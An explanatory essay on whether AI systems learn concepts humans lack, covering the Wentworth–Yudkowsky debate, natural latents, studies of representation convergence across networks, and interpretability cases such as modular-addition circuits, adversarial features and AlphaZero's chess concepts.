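# Unnatural abstractions: can a designer read the concepts an AI learns if the system is built to be transparent?

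## How the question arose

An AI system that learns from data sorts the world into its own categories. Some match human categories closely, and others may not match at all. A *concept*, or *abstraction*, is a category or variable that a mind or model uses to summarise many particular cases. "Tree" is a concept, and so is "temperature", which summarises the motions of more molecules than anyone could track. An *ontology* is the whole set of concepts that a mind or model uses to represent the world. An *unnatural abstraction* is a concept that a system relies on but humans do not share, and that nobody would expect humans to arrive at.

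Unnatural abstractions worry people who work on AI safety, because a designer who cannot tell what a system's concepts refer to will struggle to predict or correct the system. One proposed remedy keeps the strange concepts but makes the system's inner workings observable and ties every concept to some part of them, so that the designer can look up what even an alien concept stands for. The proposal comes from a short comment on a June 2024 blog post and is easiest to understand as part of the argument already under way there.

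### The exchange of June 2024

On 10 June 2024, John Wentworth, a researcher who works on the theory of abstraction, published *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* on the forum LessWrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known proponent of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Wentworth uses "delta" to mean a small difference in belief that produces many large ones. He pictures two people running the same program, with one parameter set to 5 in one copy and 0.3 in the other. As the program runs, their beliefs about many things come to differ.

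Wentworth guessed that one such parameter, whether AIs will share human concepts, accounts for most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky. Wentworth mostly thinks they will. He is the author of the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay critical of the hypothesis, describes it as the expectation that a wide variety of cognitive systems will converge on the same compact summaries of the world. Yudkowsky rejects this, as Wentworth reads him. As evidence, Wentworth quoted item 33 from a list of reasons for pessimism that Yudkowsky published in 2022. The item is about GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, and understanding its claim requires some technical vocabulary.

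A *language model* is a program that predicts how a text continues. It handles text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and writes by repeatedly predicting the next token and adding it to the text. GPT-3 does this with a *neural network*, a long sequence of simple arithmetic steps, mostly multiplications and additions. The adjustable numbers in those steps are called *weights*, and GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. The weights start at random values, and training repeatedly adjusts them slightly to improve the model's predictions on an enormous body of text, so no engineer chooses their final values. When the finished network runs, each step passes a list of numbers to the next, and the list at any intermediate step is a *hidden state*. Whatever concepts the model has must be somewhere in the weights and hidden states, but these numbers have no labels, so a developer can't identify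 the concepts just by printing them out.

In item 33, Yudkowsky makes two complaints about this situation. The first is that the numbers are opaque. The second is that whatever lies behind them is probably so alien that little of it would translate into human thought, even for someone who could see past the numbers. Solving the first problem would not necessarily solve the second.

Wentworth then asked what he would believe if he changed his own parameter to Yudkowsky's. He concluded that if human concepts have no faithful translation into an AI's ontology, nobody can give the AI human values or get it to follow instructions reliably, because the meanings of the words do not carry over. *Interpretability*, the study of what goes on inside models, would yield at best some weak rules of thumb that fail in new situations. He wrote that a 99% probability of doom would be reasonable in such a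 world, and he put the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about concepts at 10 to 20%. He acknowledged that this was a simplification, and that he actually has in mind a case where a translation exists but is very long in the AI's internal language, so a builder would need great precision to instil it.

Yudkowsky replied the next day, and his reply was much milder than item 33. He expected human and AI concepts to differ by degrees. Where the AI is predicting the natural world, he expected some noticeable agreement, and it would not have surprised him to find distinct thoughts about electrons. He expected less agreement on concepts that concern actions and what one can do with things. He thought the largest differences would appear in *reflective* concepts, those whose boundary depends on facts about the one who holds them, such as "easy to understand". He added that human values and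 corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off) are both heavily reflective, so if he is right, AI and human concepts will differ most where safety researchers most need them to agree.

Another participant in the thread compared the 2022 and 2024 statements and could not tell whether Yudkowsky had changed his mind or had just written more carefully in conversation than in what he had called a rant. Either way, the graded version is more useful because it is easier to test. "Utterly alien" is hard to check, but an experiment could provide evidence on whether an AI's physical concepts match human ones while its self-referring concepts do not.

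Yudkowsky also raised a separate worry, that machine learning cannot reliably aim an AI at any target its builder picks, even one that translates fairly well into the AI's concepts. He guessed that this accounted for more of their disagreement. Wentworth doubted it, since he does not expect that kind of training to aim an AI reliably either. A year and a half later, in the same discussion, Wentworth partly conceded the point about reflective concepts. He agreed that an AI would not use "easy to understand" internally as a human does, but thought many kinds of mind might still need the human version of the concept to predict humans.

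### Why the concepts matter for safety

Language models already discuss human affairs in human terms, so a reader may doubt that there is a problem. One commenter argued to Wentworth that if a smarter system can understand human concepts, it can surely use them on request, and the only open question is whether its goals would lead it to.

Wentworth answered with a toy example, an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. The simulation includes human brains, so humans and their concepts are in it somewhere. But the AI doesn't reason with concepts like "person" or "company", and an instruction in its native terms would have to be written in terms of fields. He does not expect real systems to work like this. The example only shows that an AI could be very capable without sharing human concepts. Another commenter quoted a less extreme example from a report by the Alignment Research Center,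 in which humans think in terms of rigid bodies and fluids while the AI thinks in terms of atoms and the void.

Suppose someone tells an AI to optimise a company in a way that its owners would accept after long deliberation. The AI can pursue that goal only as it represents it, and Wentworth observes that the represented goal "is expressed in the AI's ontology". The AI's concept of the company, or of acceptance, may match the owners' concept in every case that came up in training but differ from it in a new situation.

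The commenter answered that the AI can predict whether a human would say something counts as the company, and go by that prediction. This seems right when a human is available to judge. A third participant replied that the trouble starts when no human is there. The system then has to decide what a hypothetical person would accept, using whatever internal stand-in for human approval it learned in training. How serious the problem is therefore depends a good deal on how much an AI does unchecked, and on how far its stand-in drifts from human judgment in those cases.

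Understanding human concepts is different from relying on them. One person in the thread rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis but still expects powerful AIs to understand humans perfectly well. They argue that the human picture of the world produces some prediction errors, and that a system with far fewer errors would need a different picture. Such a system could still understand the human picture, including its flaws, without using it to make decisions, much as a historian of science understands the theory of phlogiston.

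Fluent talk about human values is thus weaker evidence than it looks. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* critiques the document in which the company Anthropic sets out how its model Claude should behave. It grants that language models display and act on a nuanced understanding of human values, and counts this as good news, but questions how precise that understanding is. Two concepts can agree on all ordinary cases and still disagree on extreme ones, and a system that searches hard for the highest-scoring option tends to end up at an extreme one.

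Wentworth's own research programme also needs the concepts to be readable. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (Wentworth, 2025) describes a plan to understand abstraction well enough that interpretability works, then look through an AI's internal concepts for a good target and redirect the AI's own search process towards it. This can only work if the target is among the AI's concepts. A commenter there objected that natural abstractions may well exist, but that concepts which depend on a particular mind's architecture are an exception, such as love, humour and probably consciousness. Yudkowsky raised the same worry about reflective concepts.

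### The proposal in four premises

The question comes from a comment whose author the archived discussion does not identify. The commenter accepts Yudkowsky's prediction that AI concepts will not coincide with human ones, because an AI's internals differ so much from human experience, but considers this fatal only for the kind of AI that people now build. The commenter proposes training an AI that learns concepts only by grounding them in its own internals, that is, by linking each concept to an identifiable part or process of the system. If the designer can observe those internals, the commenter argues, the designer can interpret even odd concepts and add controls where they diverge from human ones. The AI will still have unnatural abstractions, "but they will be discoverable". The commenter calls the work monumental and desperately needed.

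As an argument, this has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The concepts an AI learns will differ from human concepts, most of all the reflective ones.
2. Engineers can build an AI that learns concepts only by grounding them in internals that its designer can observe.
3. Concepts grounded in this way stay readable to the designer, even when the designer does not share them.
4. Present methods do not produce such an AI.

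Therefore, engineers should build AIs of this different kind.

"Internals" here means everything inside a system that produces its behaviour, including weights, hidden states, procedures and any records it keeps of its own steps. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability*, which is about the accounts models give of themselves, distinguishes behavioural descriptions, such as which tokens a model produces in a given context, from mechanistic ones, which cover its parameters and other internal properties. The proposal concerns mechanistic descriptions. Knowing that a model tends to agree with its user is useful, but it does not reveal which concept the model uses when it agrees.

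Premise 4 rests on a distinction between two ways of understanding a model's internals. *Post-hoc interpretation* tries to explain a model after training that did nothing to make it explainable. Most work on language models is of this type, because the models existed before the questions about them. The makers of an *inherently interpretable* system design and train it so that the explanation is part of the computation that produces the output. *Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* proposes an ambitious system of this kind, a model of the world written in a symbolic language. Reading it would resemble getting to know a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook, which would be a great deal of work, but of a kind that people know how to do.

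A system is *transparent* if we can observe its internals and they divide into parts with stated roles. The codebase comparison also shows that a system can be transparent without being understood. Ten million lines of well-organised code meet the definition, though there may be nobody who understands them all.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Item 33 contradicts it, since Yudkowsky claimed there that the contents would fail to translate even without the wall of numbers. The case for the premise is that a designer may be able to read a concept without sharing it. A mechanic can read an oil-pressure gauge because it is connected to a known part of the engine. If every concept in an AI had a connection like that, its designer might be able to read them the same way. It is much less clear whether this works for a concept that draws on thousands of parts at once, a case the comment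 does not cover.

Premise 4 could also fail if researchers learned to read unfamiliar concepts in ordinary opaque models. In September 2022, Yudkowsky set up a prediction market on whether, by the end of 2026, anyone would have transparency into a useful pattern inside a large language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. According to a comment under *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026), he traded the probability down to 25%. The commenter takes this as a bet against interpretability, but notes that someone could also trade the probability down because they believe the patterns are all simple and there is nothing novel to find. If the patterns are all familiar, premise 1 is in doubt, and the case for a new kind of AI is much less urgent.

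Even if all four premises are granted, they don't fully support the conclusion. They don't address cost, or whether an AI built this way would be good enough at any task for people to prefer it to an opaque one. They also establish only that a designer could read the AI's concepts. Steering the AI would depend on the commenter's controls. Yudkowsky has a separate worry that builders cannot reliably aim an AI at a target even when its concepts include that target, and this applies to a transparent system until someone shows otherwise.

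## Natural and unnatural abstractions

Whether an AI's concepts will differ from human ones, as Premise 1 claims, depends on where concepts come from. Different minds in the same world should arrive at similar concepts if concepts mostly reflect the structure of that world. But if concepts mostly reflect a mind's own senses, goals and hardware, there is little reason to expect an AI to share our concepts. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is the best-known attempt to make the first view precise.

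### Three claims

Wentworth stated the hypothesis in a 2021 post, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, and split it into three claims. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, a short summary holds all the information about the system that matters far away from it. A gear contains an enormous number of moving atoms, but only its angle of rotation affects the rest of the gearbox. Convergence is the claim that many kinds of mind will learn and use roughly the same summaries. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and speech.

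"Far away" can mean distant in space, in time or along a chain of causes, and how far that is depends on the size of the thing. In an example from AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, describing a wheel atom by atom would take more than 10^26 numbers, while someone who wants to know how the wheel affects the rest of a car needs only a handful.

Wentworth explains why such short summaries exist mainly by appealing to chaos. Suppose some balls bounce around a box without losing energy. Any small uncertainty about where they started grows with every collision, and soon nobody can say where any of them is. But the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same, so an observer can still use those to predict what the box will be like much later. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP,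 he described a more general result that he calls the telephone theorem. In a world where things directly affect only their neighbours, noise wipes out all information over a long distance except what gets passed along almost perfectly at every step.

He also argues from how babies learn words. A baby can pick up "apple" from one or two examples. By his rough count, a learner with no initial preference among the possible ways of sorting images into apples and non-apples would need about 2 to the power of a million labelled images. So the baby must already treat the apple as a likely thing to have a word for. I think this is good evidence that people share strong expectations about what counts as a thing, but it doesn't settle where those expectations come from, because babies also share the same kind of brain.

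Wentworth has given a probability of 85% or more that the things people care about, such as trees and other people, are natural abstractions. He is less sure about human values themselves, partly because they vary so much between cultures. He also said in the interview that his mathematics does not yet cover mathematical concepts such as groups in algebra, though he considers them clearly natural.

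### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that its concepts can be worked out from another agent's concepts, whatever those are. This question is narrower than whether minds converge. They model a concept as a *latent variable*, a quantity that isn't directly observed but that a model uses to explain the observations.

For example, someone flips a biased coin 2,000 times. One observer sees only the first 1,000 flips, and another sees only the last 1,000. Neither knows the bias (the probability of heads), and both start by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the first observer counts 700 heads and the second counts 689, their estimates of the bias are 0.70 and 0.69, even though they saw none of the same flips. Once the bias is known, the exact order of heads and tails in one half doesn't help predict the other half.

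Call the two halves X₁ and X₂, and write Λ for a latent variable. Wentworth and Lorell define two conditions on Λ.

*Mediation* means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The coin's bias meets this condition exactly, because someone who already knows the bias can't predict the second half any better by also seeing the first.

*Redundancy* means that either half alone is enough to work out Λ:

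H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

Here H is entropy, the average uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing that half. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. In practice the condition holds only approximately, and the remaining entropy measures how far it is from holding exactly.

A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Temperature is the standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, the temperature can be measured from any reasonably large chunk, and given the temperature, the detailed motions in two well-separated chunks are independent.

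Their first theorem is that any variable that satisfies mediation determines any variable that satisfies redundancy. Any information that both halves contain has to go through the mediating variable, so that variable must contain it too. The theorem also holds approximately. If mediation fails by ε₁ bits and redundancy by ε₂, the mediating variable leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about the redundant one.

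In the coin example, the redundant variable can be whether the first half had more heads than tails. The first observer knows this, and the second can nearly always infer it, except when the coin is close to fair. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that the second observer has 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. They check this with a rough estimate: 1,000 flips determine the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so the second observer is in real doubt only in a band about 0.06 wide around one half, where the uncertainty is roughly one bit. Mediation holds exactly here, so the theorem's bound is 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The uncertainty about the majority is about one bit before anyone sees a flip, so knowing the bias removes most of it.

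The second theorem is about translation. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two halves but explain them with different variables. Alice might use the probability of heads, while Bob uses the odds or a much stranger variable. The theorem requires only that each variable satisfy mediation. Alice can then be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob chose, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

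The "if" part follows from the first theorem. The "only if" part follows from two variables Bob could choose. One is the entire record of the first half, X₁, which satisfies mediation because someone who already knows all of X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. The other is the entire second half, X₂, which satisfies mediation for the same reason. Alice's guarantee must cover both choices, so she must be able to compute her variable from either half alone, which is the redundancy condition.

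Even the coin has only an approximate natural latent. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, but the two halves give slightly different estimates of it. Rounding the bias makes the halves agree more often, but the rounded value no longer explains everything they have in common. Someone who knows only that the coin favours heads would still learn a lot about the second half from hearing that the first had 900 heads. Wentworth and Lorell say that most interesting natural latents are approximate, and sometimes none exists.

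If Alice is a human and Bob is an AI, the theorem means that the AI could have a completely different internal model and still contain the information in any human concept that is a natural latent. But it requires the AI and the human to make the same predictions about the two parts of the world in question, and a much smarter AI may predict them better. The theorem guarantees nothing about human concepts that are not natural latents. It also doesn't limit how long or complicated the translation from Bob's variable to Alice's concept is. Bob's variable could be the whole raw record, and Alice's concept would still count as a function of it.

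The paper's argument for convergence itself is less formal. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so a system that has to make its predictions through a narrow channel will tend to represent it. It is also the largest variable that satisfies redundancy, so a system that can't depend on any single input will tend to track it. This seems plausible to me as a reason to expect convergence, but it isn't a proof.

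### Four senses of "unnatural"

People use "unnatural" and "alien" for at least four different situations:

- The boundary is shifted. Both minds have the concept, but they disagree about some cases. Older texts count whales as fish, and modern biologists do not.
- There is no human counterpart. The AI uses a category that no human word or combination of words picks out.
- The translation is too long to use. The human concept can be expressed in the AI's terms, but only at impractical length.
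- Nobody has named it yet. People lack the word but would pick up the concept quickly if they met enough examples.

In the AXRP interview, Wentworth says he thinks of ordinary concepts as clusters of similar things with no sharp edge. He places the whale at the edge of both the fish and mammal clusters. Its body shape puts it nearer the fish. Once biologists could read genomes, classifying animals by ancestry became more useful for most purposes, which put the whale with the mammals. So the boundary between two concepts can move without anyone having been wrong about the animal.

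The philosophy paper *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* discusses a data-mining system that sorts items by a category with no counterpart in human language. People would at least know that it was a category, and might eventually learn it from examples. The paper also suggests that the modern concept of mass may not be fully expressible in the language physicists used before relativity. Physicists learned that concept, but they needed more than a new word to do so.

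Wentworth's quantum-field AI is different because physicists already use its basic concepts. But it lacks a compact version of "person" or "company", so the difficulty is the length of the translation, as in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. The theorem about Alice and Bob doesn't help here, because it guarantees only that a translation exists.

One participant in that discussion thought the example undermined itself. If such an AI had learned to predict text, it would constantly have to turn its simulation of a writer into the writer's next word, so some part of the system must connect fields to human language, and training would have tested that part heavily. I think this makes an impossibly long translation less likely in a language model. The worry about what happens when no human is there to judge remains, but it concerns a shifted boundary, which is a problem even when the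 translation is short.

*Abstractions are not Natural* gives the example of two learners that watch the same scene and differ only in their cameras, one colour and the other black-and-white. The first may form the concept "blue", which has no counterpart in the second. Pointing at blue things would not help the second learner, because some of them look exactly like red things in its images. But if it put a coloured filter over its lens, it could start to tell them apart and so could learn "blue".

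The easiest kind of unfamiliar concept to learn is one like snow. People who have never seen snow probably have no concept of it, but Wentworth expects that they would recognise it as a distinct thing as soon as they arrived somewhere snowy. He thinks most unfamiliar AI concepts will be like this, at least until AIs have enough hardware to use concepts too big to fit in a human brain.

Of these problems, a shifted boundary may be the most dangerous for a designer who wants to read an AI's concepts, because the concept already has a familiar label that will seem right until someone tests a case near the edge. A missing name is the least serious, because the designer can at least see that the concept is unfamiliar.

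### Goals, sensors and computing power

*Abstractions are not Natural* uses the cameras as part of a broader objection. It argues that when two systems share concepts, this is almost entirely because the systems are alike and has little to do with the world. Two systems in the same world could end up with different concepts if they had different sensors, computing power or goals.

To illustrate the last two, the essay describes a game on a grid of 36 pixels, each black or white. The player moves a cursor and can flip the pixel under it. The player scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. It could play perfectly by storing a separate rule for each pixel, but a shorter program would group the pixels into "top half" and "bottom half". If nothing in training favours short programs, the player may never form those two concepts.

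Suppose a second player has the same view and the same need to keep its program short, and differs only in its goal, which is to get white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the central square. It will probably learn "rim" and "centre" and not need "top half".

A defender of the hypothesis answered these objections in the comments. On computing power, the defender argued that a system can reason correctly without natural abstractions by working at the lowest level of detail, but that this may take exponentially more computation or data. A system can also use a concept that fits the world badly and make bad predictions. Reasoning that is both correct and efficient therefore has to use natural abstractions. I find this fairly convincing for the real world, because a system can have a separate rule for each of 36 pixels but not for every arrangement of atoms. The argument gets weaker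 as computation gets cheaper, though.

The defender conceded that minds with very different senses need more ability before they converge on the same concepts. Humans can't see infrared or radio waves, but both became useful concepts once people could build instruments to detect them. Another commenter pointed out that people who are both deaf and blind manage to use the same concepts as everyone else.

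Goals are the hardest case for the hypothesis. The defender agreed that one of the clearest ways to refute it would be to show that systems with different goals fail to converge. But the prediction of convergence applies only to systems whose goals require fairly general abilities and whose training has produced those abilities. A narrower system might use only some of the natural abstractions. Someone else suggested putting both players on the same board. Each would then need to predict the other, so the first player would have a reason to learn "rim" and "centre".

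The essay anticipated something like this with the example of honeybees, which dance to tell each other where nectar is. Humans can learn what the dance means, but this took years of study by people who specifically wanted to understand bees. The essay objects to calling that natural convergence. The shared-board reply is stronger for language models, because they are trained to predict people's writing and human concepts help with that. But this is a reason for a model to understand human concepts, which it can do without relying on them.

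The author also complained that defenders keep agreeing that many systems don't converge but refuse to count this against the hypothesis. I think this criticism is fair, because the hypothesis is hard to test if every failure can be put down to a system being too narrow or not capable enough. As the essay suggests, it would help if researchers measured how far apart two systems' goals are and predicted how much their concepts should differ. The hypothesis might then be that small differences in goals have small effects, and that only extremely different goals lead to very different concepts. The author had not found any work that does this.

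### Do trained networks converge?

The main empirical argument for convergence comes from comparing neural networks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks are becoming more alike in how they represent data, even when one handles images and the other text. It proposes that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, an idea named after Plato's theory of an ideal reality behind appearances. Wentworth and Lorell cite the paper as evidence that different networks largely share internal representations.

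The test uses pictures with captions. A vision model produces a hidden state for each picture, and a language model produces one for each caption. For each picture, the researchers find the *k* other pictures with the closest hidden states. They do the same for its caption and count how many neighbours appear on both lists. The score is the average fraction of neighbours that match. With 1,000 pairs and *k* = 10, two unrelated models would score about 1% by chance. Huh and colleagues found that the overlap grows as models become more capable.

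This result is striking because pictures and captions are very different kinds of input. But people chose the pictures and wrote the captions, so the test covers things people already notice and describe. It provides little evidence about concepts that depend on a system's own workings.

Researchers have since argued about how much of the similarity is real. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways bigger models can look more similar without being so. Greater width, meaning more numbers in each hidden state, inflates measures such as *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which compares the whole pattern of similarities among the items at once. Greater depth also inflates the result, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 40 layers each give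 1,600 comparisons, so the best match will look good partly by luck.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs, so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, and repeated the procedure. They then counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. The trend in CKA and other global measures largely disappeared. The models' sets of neighbours still overlapped, but the distances to those neighbours did not match across models. They therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on which things are near which, but not on the overall geometry.

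That may be too large a concession. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) showed that the correction can itself remove a trend when researchers apply it to the best match across layers. For LLaMA-1, a family of language models, the correction changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict the drop from features of the individual models. When they instead compared fixed layers, at the middle or the end of the language models, the trend kept its original direction. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

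There is a similar dispute about how detailed the agreement is. According to Shi and colleagues, *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that neighbour overlap collapses on larger test sets if the number of neighbours stays fixed, and concluded that the shared structure is coarse. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to the change in scale. Among 1,000 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a dog picture might show assorted other dogs. Among a million, they might all show dogs of the same breed in the same pose, details that a caption may not mention. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the test set, overlap stayed nearly stable. Coarse agreement seems compatible with the natural abstraction hypothesis, which predicts shared summaries rather than shared details.

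*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) looked for larger-scale agreement differently, by comparing *minimum spanning trees*, which join all the items with the shortest possible total length of links. It found that these converge too. But in the vision and language pairs that Shi and colleagues studied, about 88% of the links that two models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the neighbour result.

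Untrained language models can score as more similar to each other than trained ones do. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, and reported an average CKA of 0.864 for models with random weights and 0.612 for trained models. The paper attributes much of the similarity to shared architecture, and finds that what remains after training is concentrated in the stages that process the input, before the model settles on an answer. Width inflates CKA, so I would not read too much into the exact numbers, but they do show that a high score by itself is poor evidence that two models have learned the same thing about the world.

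*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that similar structure does not establish what a representation is about. It proposes studying how a system uses its representations in particular tasks. That would also be a better test for shifted boundaries, because two models could have the same nearest neighbours for every photograph in a test set and still differ in which photographs they classify as showing a person.

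## Learned concepts that people had no words for

A similarity score compares two whole networks, so it can't show what any single concept is. To learn whether a trained network relies on concepts that people lack, someone has to extract one and work out what it does. Researchers have done this in a handful of systems, from a tiny network that adds numbers to a chess program stronger than any human player.

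### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the most complete account of an unexpected concept in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the type of network behind language models, to add two whole numbers modulo 113. In modular addition the count wraps around as it does on a clock face, returning to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 is 150 − 113, or 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised those answers and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the unseen sums right, so it must have learned a general method.

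A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total was too big. The network instead turns each number into an angle, and stores the angle as its cosine and sine. It does this at five *frequencies*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, adding 1 to a number turns the angle by 14/113 of a full circle, or about 44.6°. Ignoring whole turns, the number 100 ends up at 140.2° and 50 at 70.1°. So the network holds −0.768 and 0.640 for 100, and 0.341 and 0.940 for 50. It combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

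cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y = (−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940) = −0.864

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y = (0.640 × 0.341) + (−0.768 × 0.940) = −0.504

These are the cosine and sine of 210.3°, which is where 37 falls on the circle. To score a possible answer with angle z, the network uses a third identity:

cos(x + y − z) = cos(x + y) cos z + sin(x + y) sin z

The result is 1 if the angle is right and lower otherwise. The correct answer, 37, scores 1, and 38 scores 0.71. But 45 scores 0.998, because eight steps at frequency 14 come to almost exactly one full turn, so the network needs several frequencies. At frequency 35, for example, 45 scores −0.99. With equal weight on all five frequencies, the total is 5 for 37 and about 1.4 for 45.

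Nanda and colleagues found the method by noticing a regularity in the weights. They applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into waves, to the weights that encode the input numbers, and only six frequencies had any appreciable strength. The later parts of the network relied on five of them. To test the explanation, the researchers removed frequencies from the network. Removing the five key frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies improved it slightly. These results are good evidence that the explanation describes what the network actually computes.

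People therefore understand this concept about as well as anyone has understood anything inside a neural network. Nobody had a word for "position on the circle at frequency 14", but the mathematical ideas behind it were centuries old, so the concept was "unnatural" only in the mildest of the four senses: it lacked a name. The case supports the claim that an opaque network can hide a concept its builders didn't expect. It also shows that post-hoc interpretation can recover such a concept, at least from a single-layer network trained on a task mathematicians already understood completely.

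Later researchers asked whether other networks learn the same thing. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis from modular addition to other operations, such as combining two reorderings of a list. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), follow-up work renamed the original method "Clock" and found that different training settings could produce a qualitatively different mechanism for the same sums. Transformers also used far fewer frequencies than one-layer networks without attention, which used about half as many frequencies as there were numbers to add. The paper looks for one abstract algorithm behind all these variants.

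The general idea seems to recur. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and trigonometric identities in an image-generating model that had learned to do modular addition with pictures. But a designer who understands one network still has to check the next, because a change in training settings may change the details.

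### Image features that people cannot see

Someone can make a network that classifies images change its answer by altering a picture too slightly for people to notice. The altered picture is called an *adversarial example*, and many researchers regarded such examples as bugs in the networks.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks fooled by adversarial examples are responding to real patterns in the data. They called these patterns *non-robust features* and described them as highly predictive, but brittle and incomprehensible to humans. A tiny change to the picture can reverse a brittle feature.

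In their main experiment, the researchers built a training set of deliberately mislabelled pictures. For example, they would alter a photograph of a dog until a trained network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat", although a person would still clearly see a dog. In one version, as *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) explains, only the non-robust features helped predict the labels. A new network trained on these pictures still learned to classify unaltered images, so the invisible patterns must have carried real information about cats.

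This case is harder to reconcile with the natural abstraction hypothesis than the circle is. One network's features, invisible to people, were useful to another network, which suggests that networks can converge on a feature that people don't share. Wentworth's hypothesis makes separate claims about convergence and human-compatibility, and only the claim about convergence seems to hold here.

Researchers have since disputed how alien these features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposed that many of them are linked to things people recognise. A network might respond to a small but very predictive part of a cat, such as its whiskers, and an attacker could exploit that response without changing how the whole animal looks. If this is right, the feature is an odd fragment of a human concept, and a person might learn to recognise it with some help.

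*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are as useful as natural ones. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone, and the paper concludes that it can't. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* adds that the original theory doesn't cover every adversarial example. Some exploit non-robust features, while others, which it calls adversarial bugs, exploit blind spots in one set of weights. Adversarial bugs aren't concepts in any useful sense, so a strange response from a network isn't always evidence of a strange concept.

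Nobody understands non-robust features the way Nanda and colleagues understood the circle. Researchers can define them statistically and build datasets around them, but they can't see one in a picture. This is a problem for the simplest version of premise 3, because the researchers had access to every pixel and every weight. They lacked a division of the network into parts with stated roles. It's an open question whether such a division would make these features readable or just produce a part whose role nobody could describe.

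### AlphaZero's chess concepts

Chess allows a better test of whether people can learn a machine's concept, because it is easy to check whether a person who has studied it finds better moves. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without training on human games. Even so, much of what it learned is familiar. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the network's internal activity. In one respect this is stronger evidence for convergence than the comparisons of pictures and captions, because people didn't supply the training examples.

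Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for concepts that were not familiar. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. For any position, the search therefore contains the continuation AlphaZero prefers and others that it rates lower. The researchers assumed that some concept accounts for the preference, and that it corresponds to a direction in the network's hidden states. They looked for a list of numbers, v, that satisfies this condition at every step:

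v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

z⁺ is the hidden state for a position in the preferred continuation, and z⁻ is the one for the matching position in a worse continuation. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, so a higher total means more of the concept is present. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by avoiding something. Many lists can satisfy these conditions, so the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size. This tends to set most entries to zero, which keeps the concept simple.

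The researchers used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. This favoured concepts that the program had learned late. The candidate concepts then had to pass two filters.

The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely agreed with the final version on positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. They also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to separate learning the concept from general improvement. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

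The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers fed the network positions from AlphaZero's own games and from human games, and collected the hidden states that each set produced. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its list of numbers more accurately from the AlphaZero set than from the human set. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

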